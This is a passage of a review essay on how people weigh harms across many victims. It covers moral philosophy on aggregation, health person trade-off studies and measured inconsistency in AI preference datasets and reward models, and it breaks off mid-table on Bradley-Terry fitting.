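Doctor and colleagues prove that anonymity and marginality, together with some standard assumptions about rational choice, are enough to give each improvement in health a single value. The trade-off rate between two improvements is the ratio of their values, so the rate between A and C equals the rate between A and B multiplied by the rate between B and C. Additivity is needed only for the more common method, which assigns a value to each state of health and calculates the value of an improvement by subtraction. People can therefore violate additivity and still pass the ratio test.

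Most of the 113 students in their experiment did not meet the conditions exactly. About 40% were indifferent in each of two tests of marginality, and about 25% were indifferent in both. In the test of additivity, 70% preferred to give everyone some improvement, according to *The development of a utility basis for the person tradeoff (PTO) measure* (2009), a conference abstract of the same study.

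Exact indifference is a demanding standard, and some failures to meet it may be noise. Thirty students happened to get the same marginality question twice, and 20% changed their answer. But the preference for helping everyone was too common to dismiss as noise. Some economists had recommended person trade-offs because they capture people's views about fairness. If those views concern how benefits are spread across a population, researchers who use the usual formula will mistake them for views about how severe a condition is.

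### Small gains for many people

Fang, Su and Wu (2025), in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, asked a representative sample of 500 Chinese adults directly about the spread of benefits. One programme always gave 100 years of healthy life in total, split as one year each for 100 patients, two years for 50, five for 20, 20 for five or 50 for two. A second programme gave ten years to each patient, and participants said how many patients it would have to help for the two programmes to be equally good. Anyone who cared only about total years would always answer ten.

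When the first programme gave 100 patients one year each, 89% of participants favoured spreading the years among more people. When it gave two patients 50 years each, about 75% favoured concentrating them on fewer people. Fang and colleagues estimate that the preference switches at a gain of 4.6 years per patient. Earlier studies in Europe had found the opposite switch, with people favouring larger gains for a few when the alternative was a very small gain for many.

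The range of possible answers may explain the new result more simply. Participants could answer up to 100 in the one-year task, 50 in the two-year task, 20 in the five-year task and 200 in the last two. People who gave answers near the middle of each range would appear to favour spreading in the first two tasks and concentrating in the last two. In the five-year task, ten was near the middle of the range, and participants split almost evenly between the two. About half the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, and their answers about the largest gains were also unstable. The 4.6-year threshold may therefore reflect the questionnaire's design more than what people value.

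Researchers who measure the world's burden of disease give each condition a disability weight between 0 (no loss of health) and 1 (death), and they now rely less on person trade-offs to set these weights. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* reports that a panel of health professionals set the original weights by making person trade-offs for 22 conditions and placing the rest by analogy. For the current weights, described in *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, members of the public read short descriptions of two people and chose the healthier one. The researchers still needed a version of the person trade-off, which compared programmes that save lives with ones that prevent disease, to place the conditions on the scale from 0 to 1.

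*Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* reports that people's answers to the paired choices were quite stable when repeated, but that earlier web surveys had produced poor data on trade-offs. The Dutch team left out the trade-off questions and used the international weights to anchor its scale instead. Developers who collect only pairwise choices about AI answers have no such anchor. If the labels never compare different numbers of victims, they can show that raters consider a death worse than a broken leg, but not how many broken legs raters would consider as bad as a death.

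## Which departures from counting are mistakes

A rater might refuse to call any number of mild headaches worse than one death. To correct that label, a developer needs a view about what the rater should have answered, and moral philosophers disagree about this case. Their arguments rely on imagined rescues rather than experiments, and none of those discussed below concerns AI outputs. The arguments still help a developer distinguish patterns in preference labels that are errors on almost any moral view from those that are errors only if one side of the dispute is right.

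### From one death to 500 million headaches

*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) describes a sequence of outcomes that starts with one death and runs through mutilations, broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. At each step the harm gets milder and the number of victims grows. Here is a short version with invented numbers.

| Outcome | Harm | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death | 1 |
| B | Paralysis of both legs | 100 |
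| C | Loss of a hand | 5,000 |
| D | Broken leg | 100,000 |
| E | Sprained ankle | 5 million |
| F | Mild headache for a day | 500 million |

Many people would accept each step on its own. A hundred cases of paralysis seem worse than one death, 5,000 lost hands seem worse than a hundred cases of paralysis, and so on down to the headaches, which seem worse than the sprained ankles. If "worse than" is transitive, the headaches (F) must then be worse than the death (A). But many of the same people would say that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. Their six judgements form a cycle, in which each outcome from B to F is worse than the one before it, and A is worse than F.

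Changing the numbers doesn't remove the contradiction. Someone who thinks it takes 10,000 cases of paralysis to outweigh a death can multiply every later number by 100. The sequence then ends with 50 billion headaches, which still can't outweigh a death if no number of headaches can.

### Letting the headaches win

Norcross gives up the judgement that A is worse than F. He thinks that enough headaches are worse than a death, and even that killing an innocent person could be permissible if nothing else would stop the headaches.

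Norcross's main argument is that the other judgements are harder to give up. Someone who blocks the sequence at its first step would have to say that one death is worse than any number of severe mutilations, even the mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross finds it even less plausible that some milder harm is worse than any number of the harms below it.

He also argues that most people already trade lives for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives a year, but it would somewhat inconvenience a large number of drivers. Few people think the government must impose one. Norcross considers eight possible differences between this case and the headaches, and thinks none justifies treating them differently. For example, drivers may have accepted the risk of a crash, but children in the back seat and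 people who die from exhaust fumes have not.

Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, calls the analogy dubious and argues that the main argument depends on a false assumption. Even if enough cases of a slightly milder harm can always outweigh a worse one, a sequence of such steps might never get from a death to a headache, because the steps could keep shrinking. Using only five steps avoids this problem, but each step is then larger and easier to reject.

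The research on numbing gives Norcross some support, because people may refuse to let headaches outweigh a death only because they can't imagine 500 million headaches. The same doubt applies to the judgement that 500 million headaches are worse than five million sprains, though for that judgement the rater only has to see that one number is a hundred times the other.

### Refusing to add at all

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines having a drug that can save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who each need a fifth. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance, and he would do the same if the drug could save fifty people instead of five.

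Taurek asks what anyone could say to David if he owned a drug that could save either him or five other people. If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than his own, he could reply, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, just as he would, so nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. Taurek likewise thinks that many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

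He rejects all five steps from A to F because each relies on adding up harms to different people. But he doesn't think the worst individual harm must always come first. He thinks a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life, because the arm's owner would be allowed to make that choice.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, starts his reply here, by asking whether the bystander and the owner of the arm could differ. An obvious candidate is that people are allowed to give their own interests extra weight, but this gives a bystander no reason to give those interests extra weight too.

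Cohen (2014) argues in *Don't Count on Taurek* that refusing to count leads to inconsistent choices. This might happen when groups overlap. Suppose a rescuer can save Ann alone, both Ann and Bill, or Carol. A rescuer who ignores numbers would toss a coin between Ann and Carol, and also between the pair and Carol. If a coin toss means that two options are equally good, saving Ann alone must be as good as saving both Ann and Bill, which is absurd. Taurek could reply that tossing a coin only shows that he has no preference. He admits in a footnote that it isn't obvious how his approach would handle such groups.

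A rater who followed Taurek would choose at random between one death and fifty and might answer differently the next day, which would look like carelessness in a dataset.

### Adding only harms of similar weight

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station, getting painful electric shocks. The station can rescue him now, which would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, or leave him in pain for an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him at once, however many people are watching. He allows that numbers can matter when the milder harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the worse one, but missing part of a match is not.

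Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, turns this idea into a rule. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the largest total of claims that count, weighted by strength.

To decide which claims count, Voorhoeve imagines that someone can use their own medicine either on themselves or on a dying stranger. They may cure their own paralysis, so paralysis counts against a death. They may not cure their own headache while the stranger dies, so headaches don't count against a death, however many people have them. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, defends limited summing in another way that also starts from what can be justified to each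 individual.

Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% said enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Another 31% said neither could, and only 4% agreed with Norcross that both could. Voorhoeve warns that people with an interest in the question were probably overrepresented. The survey shows that limited summing appeals to many people who have studied ethics, but it doesn't show that the view is correct or that hired raters share it.

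Defenders of limited aggregation also disagree about which harms are serious enough to weigh against a death. Tomlin (2017) notes in *On Limited Aggregation* that Frances Kamm thinks it would be disrespectful to a dying person to help people facing paralysis of the legs instead, but not to help people facing paralysis of all four limbs.

Someone who follows Voorhoeve's rule can make all six choices in the sequence without contradiction, because the rule is about whom to help and doesn't rank outcomes. Choices of this kind can form a cycle even for someone who only wants to maximise happiness. In Tomlin's example, three people compete for a prize, and one would be miserable about losing to one rival but not to the other.

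### When a third option changes the choice

Under limited summing, the best choice between two options can depend on a third. In Voorhoeve's example, a rescuer can save a thousand people from paralysis or a billion people from losing a finger. A lost finger counts against paralysis, and a billion lost fingers outweigh the thousand cases of paralysis, so the rescuer should save the billion. Now suppose the rescuer could also save one person from death. A lost finger doesn't count against a death, so the rescuer disregards the billion lost fingers. The thousand cases of paralysis outweigh the death, and the rescuer should save the thousand.

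Norcross, Parfit and John Halstead have objected to this. The rescuer would need to find out whether the dying person could be saved, despite knowing that the answer will never lead to saving that person. It also seems strange to show respect for a dying person by helping somebody else.

Voorhoeve replies that ordinary promises work the same way. Suppose someone with a spare room would rather live alone, and isn't obliged to take in an asylum seeker. Then an old friend asks to stay, which the person promised years ago to allow. Living alone would now break the promise, but taking in the asylum seeker would be a good enough reason to turn the friend away. The friend's request therefore changes the right choice from living alone to hosting the asylum seeker, though the friend never gets the room. The example shows that such a pattern can make sense, but not that a threatened death rules out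 saving a billion fingers in the way a promise rules out living alone.

Tomlin finds the defenders' replies convincing but thinks that groups with mixed harms raise a worse problem. In his example, a lifeboat is on its way to save a hundred people from mild impairments instead of ten people from severe ones. The crew then learns that someone in the larger group is dying. If the worst harm in the whole situation decides which harms count, the hundred mild impairments no longer count. The dying person's claim alone is weaker than the combined claims of the ten, so adding a dying person to the larger group has made it less worth saving, and the boat must turn around.

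The crew could instead compare each claim only with the strongest claim in the other group. This avoids that result, but a mild impairment can then count in one group and be ignored in the other. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends limited summing against Tomlin's objections.

Joe Horton argues that every form of limited summing faces a "fatal dilemma". James Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains this dilemma with an example about hospital wards. He assumes that four lost limbs are as bad as one death, that four lost fingers are as bad as one case of paralysis, and that lost fingers never count against a death.

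| Decision | One side | Other side | Who gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | The 5 |
| Second hospital | 100 cases of paralysis | 1,000 lost fingers | The 1,000 |
| Both together | 1 death and 100 cases of paralysis | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | Disputed |

If the limbs and fingers win the combined decision, limited summing has an absurd result. The death would win against the thousand fingers alone, but would lose once a hundred cases of paralysis were added to its side and only five lost limbs to the other. If the death and the paralysis win instead, combining the decisions reverses the result for two groups that each lost separately.

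Hart accepts the second result. He points out that limited summing can't avoid it, because pairing the same groups differently reverses the winners, so that the death beats the fingers and the paralysis beats the limbs. He compares this to football, where a team whose players are each weaker than their opposite numbers can still win by working well together. The comparison shows that combining groups can change the result, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that a death can stop a finger from counting.

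Horton has also argued that limited summing gives unacceptable answers when decisions repeat or involve risk. Suppose an official can spare one person a headache by exposing someone else to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Doing this once might be reasonable, but doing it a million times would prevent a million headaches and cause about one death, a trade that limited summing forbids. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that limited summing actually conflicts with certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together, and argues against those principles. Preference labels given one item at a time could likewise add up to a trade that the rater would reject.

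### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels suggest that all six judgements could be correct about which outcome is worse, because "worse than" may not be transitive. Temkin regards this as a serious possibility rather than an established fact.

Their best-known example takes place within one very long life, so Taurek's objection to adding up different people's pain doesn't apply. Two years of excruciating torture seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, which seem better than eight years of something milder still. The series eventually reaches a mild but permanent discomfort, such as a hangnail, yet this seems far better than the original two years of torture.

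Norcross doubts that anyone can judge the last comparison. With 25 stages, the final life would last more than 32 million years, and two years of torture would be the same share of it as 2.6 minutes is of an eighty-year life. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* avoids such durations with a twelve-stage list that starts with a month of torture, includes food poisoning and migraine, and ends with years of a mosquito bite.

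A person whose preferences form a cycle could pay to exchange the mosquito bite for a shorter bee sting, pay again at each stage up to the torture, and then pay to get the mosquito bite back. Temkin replies that this would happen only to someone who never looks beyond the next exchange. But a person who considers all twelve stages at once finds that each is worse than some other, and has no reason to avoid the torture. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* suggests instead that some pairs of experiences are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A labelling task that forces a choice would hide such pairs, as it hides ties.

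Someone can judge carefully and still produce a cycle. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, describes a rule that ranks two objects by height if their heights differ by at least two inches, and otherwise by weight. This rule can put three objects in a cycle even when it is applied without error. A similar rule for harms would rank two harms by severity when they differ greatly in severity and by the total when they are close, which would produce the cycle from A to F. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, gets cycles by giving each outcome several fixed scores and calling one outcome better than another if it wins on most of them.

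Giving up transitivity is mainly a problem when somebody has to act. Norcross imagines a trolley driver who can kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people headaches. If each outcome is worse than one of the others, whatever the driver does is wrong. Limited summing can still give an answer when every option is present. If lost hands count against a death but broken legs don't, and all six groups from the sequence need help at once, the rescuer should save the 5,000 hands.

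### Known victims and statistical ones

Suppose a health service can treat Mia, who will otherwise die, or spend the same money on screening a million healthy people. Screening would lower each person's risk of death by five in a million, so it would save about five lives.

Contractualists such as Scanlon ask whether a policy can be justified to each person it affects, which means comparing individual complaints. In this case, their answer depends on when they assess the complaints. Before any of the others fall ill (*ex ante*), Mia faces certain death and each of them would lose only a tiny improvement in their chances of survival. Afterwards (*ex post*), about five people will have died for lack of screening, each with a complaint as strong as Mia's.

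The *ex ante* view therefore favours Mia, and limited summing can strengthen her case if the other complaints are too weak to count. Tomlin notes that Michael Otsuka uses Kamm's version of limited summing to explain why many small risks of death shouldn't outweigh one certain, serious harm. It also seems unfair for Mia to bear so much risk when everyone else bears so little. But assessing complaints afterwards doesn't always strengthen the claims of unknown people. *Longtermism and aggregation* argues that people in the very far future have extremely weak claims to help from projects meant to benefit them, whether one assesses those claims beforehand or afterwards.

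The usual reply is that every statistical death is the death of a particular person. Norcross compares two laws. One would execute two voters picked at random the day after it passes. The other would execute Fred and Barney, whom officials picked at random a few minutes before the vote. He thinks the laws are obviously equally bad. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the *ex ante* view, because the first law exposes each voter to a tiny risk while the second means certain death for two people.

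Norcross also argues that it makes no difference whether anyone could ever identify the victim. In one of his examples, a computer is about to choose at random which of two prisoners to spare, but an official unplugs it and both die. One more prisoner died because of what the official did, though there is no fact about which of the two would have lived.

In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross returns to the headaches with an argument about risk. He expects most people to agree that one death is better than five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that would kill about five of them. He also expects them to agree that five million such risks are better than five million day-long headaches. If both claims are true and "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million headaches. Someone who judges risks *ex ante* can reject the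 first claim.

The argument about risk doesn't justify favouring a victim because of a name or photograph, since two people with the same illness face the same danger whether or not the rater has seen a picture of one of them. The argument might justify some of the extra money that donors gave when Habitat for Humanity had already chosen a family, because that family stood to gain a house, whereas before the choice each family had only a chance of one. Taurek would let people save a friend rather than five strangers, but raters rarely know the victims they read about.

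### What counts as a mistake in a label

Neither full nor limited summing supports psychophysical numbing, the tendency to give each extra life a little less weight than the last. Under Voorhoeve's limited rule, a hundred equal claims that count have a hundred times the weight of one. Taurek's view doesn't support numbing either, because it gives no weight to numbers at all.

Limited summing also doesn't justify the ratio inconsistency in the health surveys. In a direct comparison, someone who thinks mild harms never outweigh very severe ones should ask for more mild cases than their other answers imply, or refuse to give a number. Respondents usually asked for fewer.

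The table leaves out disagreements about the facts and assumes that a change of wording doesn't change what happens to anyone.

| Pattern in the labels | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly judging more victims of the same harm to be better | Nearly every view condemns it | Even Taurek supports only a random choice |
| Changing the answer when only the wording changes | Nearly every view condemns it | The outcomes are the same |
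| Favouring a stranger only because of a name or photograph | Nearly every view condemns it | The danger and the loss are the same |
| Counting each extra death for less | Full and limited summing condemn it | Equal claims that count have equal weight |
| Never letting headaches outweigh a life | Full summing condemns it | Limited summing requires it |
| Choosing in a cycle as harms get milder and victims more numerous | Full summing condemns it | Limited summing and nontransitive views allow it |
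| Switching between two options when a third appears | Full summing condemns it | Limited summing sometimes requires it |
| Refusing to let any number of cases of paralysis outweigh a death | Open | Defenders of limited summing disagree about which harms count |
| Saving one person from certain death over several statistical lives | Open | It depends on whether complaints are assessed before or after chance decides |

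## Inconsistency measured in AI preference datasets

On nearly every moral view, changing a judgement when only the wording changes is a mistake. Measuring how often people who label AI outputs do this requires data in which the same person judged the same thing twice, or judged two things that differ only in wording. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such pairs of judgements in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

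*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message. The person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the person couldn't see. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to each later message. The scores measure how much people liked an answer, not how harmful it was.

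PluriHarms does measure harm. Li and colleagues created its requests by having a language model write 11 variants of each of 5,692 original requests, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. They then selected 150 variants, most of them borderline, with at most two from the same original.

### Similar requests, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept pairs in which the same person had rated both items and the similarity score, where 1 means identical, was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

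Both figures include differences that a careful rater should show. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers, and a rater can reasonably give different answers different scores. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are eligible, rising to 54.9% in a wider pool with the same similarity threshold.

The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from 90 to 100 people rating each of only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the requests equivalent in three of these pairs and judged one request more harmful in each of the other four. In the table, a conflict means that a person scored two equivalent requests more than 30 points apart, or scored the request judged less harmful more than 15 points higher than the other.

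| Pair of requests | Average harm scores | Raters in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems, in two wordings | 80 and 65 | 24% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research, in two wordings | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives, or of its chief executive | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Winning a child's trust online: under 12, or aged 14–16 | 86 and 80 | 3% |
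| School records: grades, or wider personal details | 28 and 51 | 7% |
| Children tormenting a cat: less graphic, or more | 68 and 74 | 10% |
| Objects used for self-injury: with a stated safety purpose, or without | 63 and 68 | 11% |

On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of ratings were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, a rater gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. Across all seven pairs, 78 of 673 ratings (11.6%) conflicted. This seems a fairer headline figure than 35.7% (240 of 673), because about 106 of those 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed in the direction the researchers expected.

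The two versions in the security pair had almost the same average score, yet more than a fifth of raters scored them over 30 points apart. The averages don't show this inconsistency because some of these raters scored the first version higher and others the second.

Seven pairs are very few, and one researcher decided which were equivalent. Embeddings are also a poor guide to moral equivalence. The model treated requests about children under 12 and about teenagers as similar, and it would probably do the same with a plan to poison ten people and one to poison ten thousand. A developer who used this method to find unreliable raters could penalise those who consider the number of victims.

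### Identical answers, different scores

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers attributed 25 cases to non-attitudes, such as the greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem either balanced or evasive, and one rater scored it 87 and 54. Four cases looked like carelessness, and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

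This sorting depends on the researchers' view of what a person could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from their definition. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. The 44 cases also don't measure the rate of inconsistency, because the researchers selected them for having different scores.

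Some of these repeats may not have been separate occasions. After the opening message, PRISM showed two answers from the same model, and two replies to a "thank you" could easily be identical. A rater might then have scored one and left the other slider alone. In four of the published examples, one of the scores is exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. This is a guess based on the dataset's design, but if it is right, some of the 44 cases don't show whether opinions last.

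### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters in PluriHarms scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing these raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They measured inconsistency differently for these results. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or child harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variation in the rater's scores within the theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores, and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency.

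The trouble is that requests on one theme can differ greatly in severity, and Li and colleagues designed them to. Consider two imaginary raters.

| | Child harm, mild | Child harm, severe | Privacy, mild | Privacy, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who scores by topic | 90 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Rater who scores by severity | 20 | 90 | 20 | 90 |

The first rater's scores don't vary within either theme, so the ratio is zero. The second rater's scores vary more within each theme than in a random set, so the ratio is above 1. This rater therefore counts as inconsistent, despite following a clear rule. The 13-point gap may therefore mean that people who judge by topic are stricter than people who judge each request on its details. Even if the stricter raters really are more consistent, that wouldn't make their scores more accurate.

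The 18.6% figure matches the sum of two separate counts of flipped verdicts. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Some verdicts would probably flip with any random half of the raters too, because so many of the requests are borderline.

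Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to raters who fail consistency checks, but say nobody yet knows whether this would improve a reward model. Developers couldn't easily screen out such raters in advance, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in the ratio.

### Asking the same rater again

A direct test of consistency is to show people the same pair of answers again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. Choices that people had first marked as only "slightly better" were less stable, so the researchers dropped them from later tests.

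If each person had a settled preference on every pair and labeled against it at the same rate throughout, 68% agreement would mean that one label in five went against the person's preference (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). But people probably had no preference on some pairs and a firm one on others. With 75 comparisons, the true rate of agreement could be ten points higher or lower.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM raters after two years to try four models side by side. Each person scored and ranked the four conversations. Raters ranked their highest-scoring model first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Both judgements concerned the same conversations, so the mismatch comes from the question format rather than a change over time. Yet when people saw what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% said it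 still reflected their views. Their general principles seem to have been much steadier than their verdicts on particular conversations.

### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when the answer they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people each chose the better answer in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. After half of the choices, participants saw their chosen answer on its own and explained why they had picked it. In four of these cases, Wu secretly showed them the rejected answer instead. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 people missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the same person praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

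In about a third of the swaps, the reasons people wrote matched the answer they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered something about it even though they didn't object. Only 21% clearly described the substituted answer, and most of the rest were too vague to match to either. People may also have failed to object because they trusted the page or thought both answers were acceptable. The result therefore doesn't mean that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. The study shows how poorly people monitor their choices, but it can't show how often they would change them, because nobody had to choose again.

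### How many wrong labels it takes

In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. The main measure was the reward margin, the average difference between a model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. For a small model with 86 million parameters, the margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed. For a model with two billion, it halved at 32.6%. The smaller model's accuracy in picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

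A smaller margin is partly what a well-fitted model should produce when some labels are wrong. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between their scores should be ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.2. If a random 20% of the labels are reversed, only 74% will favour A, and the difference should be ln(0.74 ÷ 0.26), or 1.05, which is about half as large but still ranks A above B.

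Wu also generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests and had each reward model choose among them. The model trained on the original labels scored these choices lower as the share of reversed labels grew, and no better than random choices when half the labels were reversed. But every reward model's own scores for its choices kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

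The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is worrying because people's answers are least stable on close calls. However, Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas an undecided rater would pick the "wrong" answer about half the time, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm from indecision. It is a better model of a shared bias, such as most raters undervaluing large numbers of victims whenever a choice is close, because those errors would all be in the same direction.

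### Moral choices over two weeks

The most careful repeated measurements are of choices between kidney patients, not between AI answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of them the same every time. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, participants went against their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on three easy cases and 12–14% on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

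On the controversial cases, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so rushing doesn't explain these departures. Each person's answers were also less stable when the two patients scored nearly equal under the weights the researchers had estimated from all of that person's choices.

Small changes in a person's answers can add up to a different decision rule. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With one type of model, models of the same person from two sessions agreed on 80% of pairs. Models of two different people agreed on 73%, although these were fitted to more data, which probably increased their agreement. For a simulated person who followed one rule perfectly, models from two sessions agreed on 89%, so roughly half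 of the disagreement between a real person's sessions may come from the fitting rather than the person.

In the later study of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues found that participants changed 6–20% of their answers to repeated questions, and tested how this affects AI models trained on those answers. They grouped participants by whether their answers and the rules fitted to those answers stayed stable. For models trained on one person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict an answer that the person keeps changing. But predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training, which suggests that their rules had drifted.

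Other participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired, or they might have worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues point out that no one can tell the two apart from choices alone. The real rate of instability may also be higher, because the analysis kept only those of the 1,410 participants who passed attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

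### The dataset that is missing

None of these studies tests how people rating AI outputs respond to differences in the victims. PRISM records how much people liked an answer. The variants in PluriHarms can differ in severity, detail and stated purpose at once, and the kidney cases always compare one patient with another. The charity and self-driving-car games do vary the number of victims, but their players weren't judging AI outputs. No public AI preference dataset appears to systematically vary the number of victims, the severity of the harm and whether the victims are identified, and have the same raters judge every version.

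Such a dataset could start from a short scenario, such as one in which an AI-written leaflet tells patients the wrong dose of a medicine. The two items in each pair would differ in only one way.

| First item | Second item | What the pair would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 patients go deaf | 1,000 patients go deaf | Scope sensitivity, and whether more victims ever seem better |
| 10 patients go deaf | 10 patients die | The weight given to severity |
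| 10 patients go deaf | 10 patients go deaf, one of them named and described | The effect of identification |
| 10 patients go deaf | The same facts in other words | Sensitivity to wording |
| 10 patients go deaf | The identical item a week later | Ordinary slips |

With four group sizes from one to 1,000, three harms, and victims either described or not, each story would have 24 versions. Five stories, with every version shown twice, would need 240 scores from each rater. That is realistic, given that PluriHarms raters each gave 150. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between repeats so that raters don't just remember their earlier score.

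Besides scoring each version, the same raters should choose between versions side by side and answer person trade-off questions for all three pairs of harms, because a bounded scale leaves little room above a severe harm. The trade-offs would also test ratio consistency. They would need a "no number is enough" option, so that people who refuse to weigh any number of mild harms against a death don't have to invent a figure. Names should not hint at a victim's nationality, because nationality affected donations in the replication by Majumder's team. Raters should also say how likely they think each outcome is, since someone who doubts that a leaflet could deafen a thousand people may give that version a lower score without caring less about the victims.

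The identical repeats matter most for interpreting the other results. If a rater's two scores for the same item are typically 15 points apart, a 10-point difference between a named and an unnamed patient in a single story is uninformative. If the difference appeared in all five stories, it would be some evidence that naming the patient affects the scores.

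## Combining inconsistent labels and fitting a reward model

Developers usually turn preference labels into a training signal by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the pairwise choices. This can hide some inconsistencies, and it settles disagreements between raters by a rule the developer may not have chosen. The evidence for this is mostly mathematical, and the figures in the worked examples are invented. The experiments below concern chatbot answers and coffee, and none varied the number of victims.

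### One score for each answer

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

If r(A) is one point higher than r(B), raters should choose A 73% of the time, whatever the two scores are.

The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability they give to the choices that raters actually made. Fitting the model means finding the scores that maximise its logarithm, which is the sum of

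log P(winner beats loser)

over all comparisons. A real reward model uses a neural network to compute each score from the text, but developers fit it in the same way. When every answer has its own score, the best fit predicts exactly as many wins for each answer as it really had. It can still be wrong about which opponents the answer beat.

Suppose raters compare each pair from a set of three answers 100 times. The table shows how often they chose the first answer in each pair, followed by the fitted model's prediction.

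| Case | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 70% → 50% | 70% → 50% | 30% → 50% |
| Compressed | 80% → 68% | 80% → 68% | 70% → 82% |
| Reversed | 60% → 47% | 88% → 75% | 60% → 73% |

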